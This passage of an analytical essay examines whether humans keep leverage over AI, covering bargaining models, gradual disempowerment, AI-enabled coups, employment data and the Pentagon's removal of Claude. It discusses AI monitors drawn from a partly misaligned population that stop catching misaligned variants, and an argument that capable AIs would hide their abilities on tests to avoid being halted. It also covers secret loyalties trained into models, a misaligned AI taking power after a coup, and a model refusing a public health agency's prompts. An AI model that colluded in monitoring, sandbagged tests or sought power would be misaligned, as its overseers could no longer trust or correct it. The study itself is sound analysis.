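Comparative advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that people get the resources they need. If people can do any useful work for the AI, θ is below 1. But if their work accounts for only 5% of its output, the AI will give them at most 5% of the resources in exchange, a quarter of what people need in the example. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly argues that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level.

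θ measures the output that remains without people, and it can be low even if the AI needs very few workers. An AI that needed only the crew of its own power station would have a θ near 0, because it would stop without them. θ also depends on how long a break lasts, because power-station crews matter within days and chipmakers only much later, but the model has no clock.

### What people can threaten

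People can also gain leverage by making a breakdown costly. With γ above zero, the AI falls back on κ(θ − γ) instead of κθ, and people can stay above their old welfare only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

At θ = 0.9, people need γ above 0.1. If γ is 0.15, the AI would get only 75 from a breakdown, so it prefers to leave people 0.2 and make 80. But it would make 90 if people did not exist, so the arrangement is deterrence rather than mutualism. If the AI is fully independent (θ = 1), people need γ above 0.2.

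Salib and Goldstein's example of a war suggests how large γ could be. If war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% of the original total. For a fully independent AI, γ would then be 0.6, three times what people need. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 5% of resources, it could expect about 90%, and γ would be just under 0.1.

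The same damage gives a smaller γ when the AI is more capable, because γ is a fraction of what the AI can produce. Damage of 15 units is 15% of full output at κ = 100 and 1.5% at κ = 1,000. For γ to stay constant, the damage people can do would have to grow as fast as the AI's full output, and Mohseni assumes that it won't.

### Who gets the gains

Even if a mutually beneficial deal exists, the two sides may settle on a different one. Mohseni uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula, which picks the share that maximises

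(people's gain over their fallback)^(1 − p) × (the AI's gain over its fallback)^p

Here p is the AI's bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer. Suppose the AI depends on people completely (θ = 0) and people lose half their pre-AI welfare if talks fail. If bargaining power is equal (p = 0.5), people get about 36% of the resources and are a third better off than before AI. At p = 0.82 they are as well off as before. As p approaches 1, their share falls to about 7.6% and they are no better off than if talks had failed, even though the AI depends on them completely.

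An AI whose generators will run dry in two days may not be able to bargain so patiently, but Mohseni's results depend heavily on bargaining power. In one illustrative path, the AI grows more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. Trade stops benefiting people when θ is about 0.34, although a mutually beneficial share exists until θ reaches 0.67. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A mutually beneficial share existed in 62% of them, but the parties agreed on one in only 37% when the AI did not care about people at all. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

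Competition among AIs for human partners would raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ, because an AI that offered more would do better alone. At θ = 0.9, people would get at most 0.1, however strong the competition. AIs that are copies of one model might not compete at all.

But competition among people reduces what they can get from the AI. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until the one that supplies it is no better off than with no deal. Ten crews that could each run a power station have little leverage separately, even if the AI would stop without at least one of them. If they formed a union, or if only one crew had the skill, they could hold out for much more. ASML is like the single skilled crew because it is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, at least over periods long enough for new chips to matter.

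Leverage over AI therefore belongs to whoever controls a scarce input, not to humanity in general. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls something like computing power. Even if the AI doesn't care about that group at all, its members stay better off than before until θ passes 0.92. The other 95% already need the AI to care about them a great deal at θ = 0.5. But Mohseni gives the majority less bargaining power and heavier losses from a breakdown, and those two settings account for the gap between the groups at θ = 0.5.

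### How much the AI would have to care

A fully independent AI has nothing to buy from people. If they can't threaten it either, they stay above their old welfare only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives the AI's payoff a weight α on people's welfare and 1 − α on its own output, so α = 0 means indifference and α = 1 perfect alignment. Leaving people x_h costs the AI κx_h of output and gives them welfare of 0.63, which requires

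α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

With x_h = 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 at κ = 10, 0.97 at κ = 100 and 0.997 at κ = 1,000. The figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but the minimum approaches 1 as κ grows whichever units are used. A more capable AI gives up more for every acre it leaves to people, so it has to value people more.

The AI also has to care about human welfare itself. If it cares instead about a measurable stand-in, such as reported satisfaction, only part of that care helps people. If the stand-in gives half its weight to actual welfare, an α of 0.9 has the same effect as an α of 0.82.

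The trend towards perfect alignment depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI grows more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible fits the premise, since there are infinitely many, but one that wants to run a particular factory well does not. Mohseni repeated the 16,384 calculations with a goal whose value did not grow with capability. The share of cases that needed an α of 0.9 or more fell from 42% to zero, though many cases still required some care. With high independence, heavy human losses from a breakdown and strong AI bargaining power, the median α required fell from 0.984 to 0.511.

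In a rich economy, supporting people could also take a smaller share of output. If s rises in step with κ, x_h shrinks, and the amount the AI gives up by leaving people their share stays constant while its output grows. In the example with s equal to κ, an α of about 0.73 would then be enough at any level of capability, even if the AI had all the bargaining power. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that it can go on indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology reduces those needs only so far. Abundance makes moderate care sufficient, but an AI with no care at all would still gain by taking the last small share.

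### Monitors from the same population

So far the AI has acted as one party. In practice developers copy, change and retire models, and some variants spread more than others. Suppose aligned variants leave people a share x_a of the resources they hold, misaligned ones leave nothing, and each variant spreads in proportion to what it keeps. A monitor catches a misaligned variant with probability q and takes a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants then lose a fraction σq of their resources on average, and they spread faster than aligned ones whenever σq is less than x_a.

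If x_a = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and q = 0.8, a misaligned variant can expect to lose 0.4 and keep 0.6. An aligned one keeps 0.8, so the misaligned ones die out. But suppose the monitors come from the same AI population, and misaligned monitors catch nobody. If a fraction z of the population is misaligned, the chance of detection falls to 0.8(1 − z). At z = 0.4 the expected loss is 0.24, still enough to deter. At z = 0.6 it is 0.16, so misaligned variants spread, and each one that becomes a monitor makes detection weaker still. The tipping point is

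z = 1 − x_a / (σq₀) = 1 − 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

where q₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned. If AI systems got better at hiding and q₀ fell to 0.5, the tipping point would drop to 0.2. Outside monitors who kept their detection rate at 0.8 would have no tipping point, and misaligned variants would die out even from a large majority.

"Sanction" here includes a developer retiring a model and customers leaving it, which are the main forces that determine which models spread today. Mohseni compares this more to domestication than to natural selection. The result becomes worrying if AI systems come to hold and reinvest resources themselves, which property rights for AI would allow.

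One generous AI among many would not solve the problem. If several AIs care about people, each would prefer that another AI support them, and the AIs that do so grow more slowly. Mohseni proves that people's share falls to x_h or below in the end if even one AI with resources cares about people less than a single AI would have to in order to keep their share above x_h.

### Stopping before leverage runs out

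People who see the terms getting worse might stop AI development while they can. Mohseni models this in two periods. People make a deal in the first and can then keep it in place by halting the transition. If they continue, they have to bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt whenever they expect a worse deal, even if both sides would gain from continuing on terms that the AI could guarantee. But an AI whose power is rising can't easily bind its later self to such terms.

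In one numerical example, people make such wasteful halts in 65% of the possible later situations when α = 0. The share rises to 86% at α = 0.8, because a moderately caring AI gives people a better first deal, so they have more to lose by continuing. It is still 43% at α = 0.99, and wasteful halts disappear only when α exceeds about 0.995.

If people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, including an aligned one that values continuing. Mohseni shows that if highly capable AIs lose little enough by hiding their ability and are not too common, all of them hide it. Tests then fail to identify the highly capable AIs, which are the ones that matter, and hiding ability is not evidence of bad goals. Mohseni recommends that people set up binding commitments while they can still halt the process, and that they not decide whether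 to halt it based on capability alone.

### Which assumptions might be wrong

Mohseni proves these results from the definitions, but assumes that conditions will move towards the outcomes that are bad for people. The assumptions are that, as AI grows more capable, its independence and bargaining power will rise, people will lose more from a breakdown, and the AI will lose less relative to its output. The rise in independence is the best supported of these, since companies are openly trying to automate the work AI depends on, though Cotra and Lee differ by decades on how soon the companies might finish. New jobs for people might also keep appearing, in which case θ might never reach 1.

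Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, still live inside their hosts even though most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, giving the host control over them. Mohseni replies that the weaker partner survives either because the stronger one still needs it or because the stronger one controls its reproduction, as people do with livestock. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary. The US population of horses and mules fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. These cases illustrate dependence well but the rest of the argument less well, because horses, unlike people, could not strike, own land or cut off the fuel supply of the machines that replaced them.

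Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, takes a more hopeful view of independence. In a post also called *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Barnett (2024) said that Salib and Goldstein's paper matched many of his own views on governing AI. As Mohseni summarises a later post by Barnett, an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If people care only about consumption, satisfying them takes few resources, and an AI with a limited goal has little to gain by taking what they have.

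In the model this is the case of δ = 0, and Mohseni grants that people would then keep their old welfare. The mutualism would still end, because neither side would be doing anything for the other, but its end would hurt nobody. The disagreement is over whether δ would be zero. It rises even without violence if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials. People may also value the ability to correct AI as well as what they consume. Even an AI with a limited goal would then have to care enough to accept correction, and to care more the more effective the correction is. Barnett's argument is strongest for an AI with modest wants in a world with resources to spare, but nobody knows whether AI systems will have modest wants.

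Institutions might protect people by giving them something to fall back on, but Mohseni's default of γ = 0 leaves little room for this. It lets the AI fall back on the output of all the world's resources, even when people fall back on half their old welfare. At the old productivity, people would need 38% of the resources for that half (1 − e^(−0.38) = 0.32), and the AI couldn't use those resources too. If courts or armies kept 38% in human hands, a fully independent AI would fall back on 62% of its full output, which makes γ 0.38. It would then gain from a deal that left people 30% of the resources along with the benefits of its technology. People would be better off under that deal than before AI, and Hanson's retirees could live well on it.

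The difficulty is enforcing the bargain. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as an advance commitment by nearly everyone to side with whoever is under attack. This works until those with most of the power change their minds. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson answers that a group with many ties to the rest of society would hear of such a plan early and could retaliate or suggest another victim. He sees no more reason for well-integrated robots to exterminate people than for people now to exterminate retirees. But retirees have children, votes and friends among those who enforce the law. Mohseni replies that if AI systems do the enforcing, people depend on how much those systems care about them. If the limit on what AI systems may do is built into the systems themselves, it is a form of alignment.

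If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else.

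## States and firms that need fewer people

A government that needs soldiers, taxes and a working economy has reason to keep its citizens healthy and fairly content, even if its leaders care nothing for them. Companies have similar reasons to look after their workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely for reasons like these, and that the reasons will weaken as AI takes over the work. People could then lose most of their influence even if every AI system does roughly what its owner asks.

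### The argument, claim by claim

The paper starts by observing that the economy, the state and culture mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. Markets have sustained human trafficking, and states have murdered their own citizens.

The second claim is that people influence these systems in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or refuse to buy, and they do it without planning to because the systems depend on their work. A minister's order achieves nothing if officials won't carry it out, and a café has to please customers who earned their money by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

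The third claim is that both kinds of influence shrink when AI does the work. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with AI the next day, and a shop loses few sales to a boycott by people who have lost their wages. The fourth is that AI would pursue harmful rewards more effectively than people do. The owner of a website that sells attention already has a reason to publish whatever makes readers angry, and an AI that can test thousands of versions of a story will probably find ones that make readers angrier than anything an editor would choose.

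The fifth claim is that a loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to sway governments and public attitudes to smoking. The last claim is that if the economy, the state and culture all drift in the same direction, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but make few of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people can't afford necessities.

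The paper's least familiar argument is about culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly through machines. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

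### Why nobody has to break a rule

Suppose an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI agents because a competitor has done so and cut its prices. The agents settle claims accurately, and an auditor who tested each one would find nothing wrong. The insurer spends some of the savings on lawful lobbying against a tax on automation. Its former staff now pay less income tax and draw benefits, so the government relies more on taxing company profits and listens more carefully to companies.

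The government could tax the insurer heavily and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only shift the problem to the state, because citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on its payments. They would lose the leverage they had over officials as taxpayers, and officials would gain leverage over them.

How far states and firms replace people with AI depends largely on how much competition they face. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to companies that don't, and countries to face the same pressure from their rivals. That is plausible for insurers and armies. But a city's water company has no competitor, so it could keep its staff for decades if voters wanted it to.

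The essay *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, which began as a ten-minute talk and is speculative by its own account, raises a similar concern. It predicts that the largest effects of AI will come from tools that serve people too well, rather than from AI agents that threaten human survival. People who can get what they want from machines need one another less, so they have less reason to put up with one another's demands.

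### What oil does to governments

The closest existing case is the rentier state, which is funded by income from a source such as oil instead of by taxes. Kuwait's government gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from oil, charges its citizens no income tax and employs most of those who work. When the emir suspended the elected parliament in May 2024 for up to four years, he did not have to worry that taxpayers would stop paying. By contrast, Charles I of England, who had ruled without a parliament for eleven years, had to call one in 1640 because he needed money for a war with the Scots.

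*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, tested whether this pattern is general, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross estimated how well a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score on a 0–10 democracy scale five years later, after allowing for factors such as income, religion and its earlier score. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce people's demand for a say in government, oil money pays for security forces, and growth based on oil moves few people into the schooling and jobs that help them organise.

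Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) disputed the claim that relying on natural resources makes countries less democratic. Nigeria differs from Denmark in far more than oil, and some of those differences may explain both its politics and its reliance on oil. For example, a government that frightens off every other business will end up with an economy that is mostly oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past and with similar countries that had few resources. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources, and many of their estimates showed a slight shift toward democracy.

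In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data and found that oil did harm democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil from foreign companies. Before then, the companies had kept much of the profit, so oil did less to make rulers independent of taxpayers. If that is right, who collects the oil money matters more than how much oil a country has.

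By that standard, AI cannot yet have had much of oil's effect on governments. Most of the income from AI goes to companies, and governments still rely largely on taxes on wages. In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes made up more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. AI would be much more like oil if wages shrank and governments relied on taxes from AI companies instead, and many proposals for sharing the wealth from AI would create that reliance. Norway's experience suggests that this need not undermine democracy. The country was a stable democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

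The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger. Their rulers still have to hire soldiers and police, who can refuse an order, while AI might do that work too. But the Gulf states also provide evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and the economy could not run without them, yet they have almost no political rights. Each is easy to replace, like the competing crews in Mohseni's bargaining model. An institution can need workers in general without listening to any of them, so people who cannot organise may have less influence to lose than the paper supposes.

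### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, doubts that gradual disempowerment would reach everybody. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes that he wrote after a couple of days with the paper, he accepts that people may stop earning wages. But some would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest the income for them. If AIs are not paid, all income goes to human owners. Even if they are paid, developers can quickly make more copies, which may push AI wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. People with money would also still decide which films and ideas sell. Davidson expects extreme inequality among people.

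Davidson also questions whether the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are truthful, they will warn these leaders about what is coming, and the group is small enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that every human losing power despite successful technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

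The paper's defenders, including some of its authors, reply that ownership means little unless a state enforces it. A worker who loses savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. They also expect an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than its head, much as British officials collect customs duties in the name of the King, who has no say in how the government spends them. Critics point out that the English monarchy lost its powers through a civil war, a beheading and a later revolution, which looks more like a takeover than a slow decline. Both descriptions fit part of the history, since the royal veto, last used in 1708, lapsed without a war.

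The two sides disagree partly over what "alignment" means. The defenders think gradual disempowerment could still happen if alignment means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. They agree that it could not happen if alignment means acting on what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Even under the weaker definition, Davidson worries much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

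Davidson also tried to make the best case for the paper, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies whose systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. In his scenario, people who let their AIs act freely get ahead, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that an AI's pointless projects are as good a use of resources as any. They prefer AIs that play down the long-term risks, so companies sell more AIs that do this. Careful investors keep some control for a while, but they are a shrinking minority.

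Davidson would leave most work on the problem until later, because a slow process gives people time to study it and AI could help them respond. That assumes people will still be able to act. They would respond through strikes, votes and taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect all of these to become less effective. Even if Davidson is right that a few owners would keep their power, everyone else would have lost theirs.

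### Seizing power without much help

Davidson worries more about people who deliberately use AI to take over a country. He wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. AXRP's interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI, which has always required help from many others.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The regular army would not fire on them, but civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off power and water. Kapp could not run the capital without these people's cooperation, and he gave up after about four days. Soldiers can also help defeat a power grab by obeying orders slowly. After South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, 190 members of parliament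 got into the building and voted to end it. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts, and the model might pass that loyalty on to the systems it helps build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for hacking, weapons design and strategy, work that would otherwise take thousands of experts.

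Coups have never needed the support of most soldiers. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers mostly join whichever side they expect to win. A few plotters may therefore succeed if they capture the radio station and sound confident. This makes people a weaker check on coups than they first appear. They can still refuse to cooperate after a coup, as Kapp found, but AI could make that refusal matter less.

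AI might be a better check on coups than people are. A plotter can bribe or frighten soldiers one at a time, but every copy of a well-trained model would refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse such requests and to check the models for hidden loyalties, and they want several parties to have access to the most capable systems. Anyone able to alter the weights could change all the copies at once, though, so the safeguard depends on who may set and change a model's limits. That question is also part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude.

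If a small group used AI to seize power, an AI takeover might become more likely. The group would have to trust the AI with weapons and would have few loyal people to watch it. A misaligned AI could help with the coup and then keep the power for itself.

Neither kind of ruler could ignore workers at first. An AI force that guards the capital still needs electricity, and a strike like the one in 1920 could work while people run the power stations. Companies are likely to automate office work well before they automate all repairs, so the people who could stop a coup may increasingly be technicians rather than civil servants.

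### Are employers replacing people yet?

If institutions are starting to need fewer people, employment should be one of the first places to show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Total employment at the firms in the study rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs that AI could affect most.

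Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

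AI probably caused some of this, but nobody knows how much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it caused all of it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies.

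French evidence looks similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's news report on the study, *IA générative*, cites 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

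Evidence from Canada gives less support to the idea that AI is responsible. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) finds the weakness concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in places like shops and restaurants, where a chatbot can replace few of them. The Bank of Canada does find that the risk of unemployment has risen in highly exposed occupations, mainly because unemployed people find it harder to get hired, but it measures that rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

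Genre and Parpais report on a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that studies cannot yet determine the total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

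None of these studies measures influence. A firm that hires fewer 23-year-olds still needs its 40-year-olds, who may for now have more leverage than before because they know things nobody has written down. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, along with the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI. They also warn that firms and workers who expect automation will stop investing in human skills before it arrives. If enough firms stop training 23-year-olds in 2026, then by 2043, when those people are 40, few people will be able to take over the work when an AI system fails, or to threaten to stop doing it.

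## The Pentagon and Claude: removing a model an institution uses

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Several civilian agencies began blocking it within hours. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave itself six months to stop using it. The dispute was over the terms on which Anthropic would let the military use Claude. No AI resisted removal, but the case shows what happens when a large institution tries to remove a model it has built into its work.

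### What the department used, and on what terms

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) mentions press reports that the company had raised concerns with one contractor, Palantir, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Lin's order does not say what Claude did in that or any other operation.

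The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

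### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

The Pentagon answered that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Amodei said the limits applied to broad areas of use, not to operational decisions. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, the Pentagon's complaint had some basis, because a commander might have had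 to wait for a company's permission.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a legal label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the act is for companies essential to national security.

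Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a broad ban. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

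### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to challenge him in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
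| Interim ruling | 26 March: suspends the designation | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

The government's case in California rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it running. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests before deciding whether to install it.

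The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software vendors could try the same, and that Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and criticised the department in public. She ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing, and misapplied a law about covert sabotage to an open contract dispute. She also stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

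In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly, as requiring no bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote, in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They were unpersuaded by the company's point that it had no remote "kill switch", because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

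The judges also disagreed with Lin about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes them as noting that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when the company refused a contract term.

### Is a developer's influence a security risk?

The majority has a good point about the department's dependence on Anthropic. A frozen copy of Claude would keep working, but within a year or two it would be far behind what rival armies were using. The department therefore needs new versions. Anthropic decides how those versions behave, and tests find only the problems that testers think to look for.

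A model can refuse an institution's requests without anyone acting out of malice. In a small incident in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. This happened because Anthropic had trained the model for the general public, not because of a contract term. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A public health agency could wait for the fix, but an army in combat might not be able to.

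Every developer has this influence. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also read one of its filings as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by signing. If so, replacing Anthropic with another developer does not change the technical risk. The department gains a supplier with fewer objections, which may be worth having, but that supplier can still alter its model.

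Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. "Manipulate" appears in the statute alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The ruling could also affect one of the safeguards against coups proposed by Davidson and colleagues, training models to refuse to help with them. This training changes a model's design so that it will not perform certain tasks, and under the majority's reading the developer's good motives would be no defence. The court did not consider such a case, and helping with a coup is not a lawful use. But a model has to refuse before any court has ruled on what is lawful, and a developer that fears the label may train fewer refusals into the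 models it sells to armies.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

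### What removal involved

In early March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. CBS News reported that the systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using Claude on defence work by the same deadline. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for mission-critical activities with no workable alternative.

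The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that Davies wanted officials to start with the most critical systems, such as nuclear weapons. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, which then had to certify that they had complied. One observer told the paper to expect "a flurry of waiver requests", partly because a contractor may struggle to show that its software contains no open-source code from Anthropic.

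Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September, but on 2 April Davies issued a second memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained the new memo, which was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The likely reason is Lin's interim ruling a week earlier, which suspended one designation but left the department free to change suppliers.

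Civilian agencies moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot can open a different one, but a model inside other software is harder to replace. Programmers write and test their instructions for a particular model, and another model may respond to them differently, so they have to adjust the instructions and repeat the tests. The Pentagon then has to approve the new model for secret networks, and its users have to learn where the replacement is weaker. If the Pentagon vetted a new supplier at the pace it vetted Anthropic, clearance alone would have taken three times the 180 days, so the replacement had to come from a company that had already completed most of the vetting.

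OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's order. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI first accepted the demand for unrestricted use, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. The Pentagon's new supplier therefore also set conditions on the use of its models.

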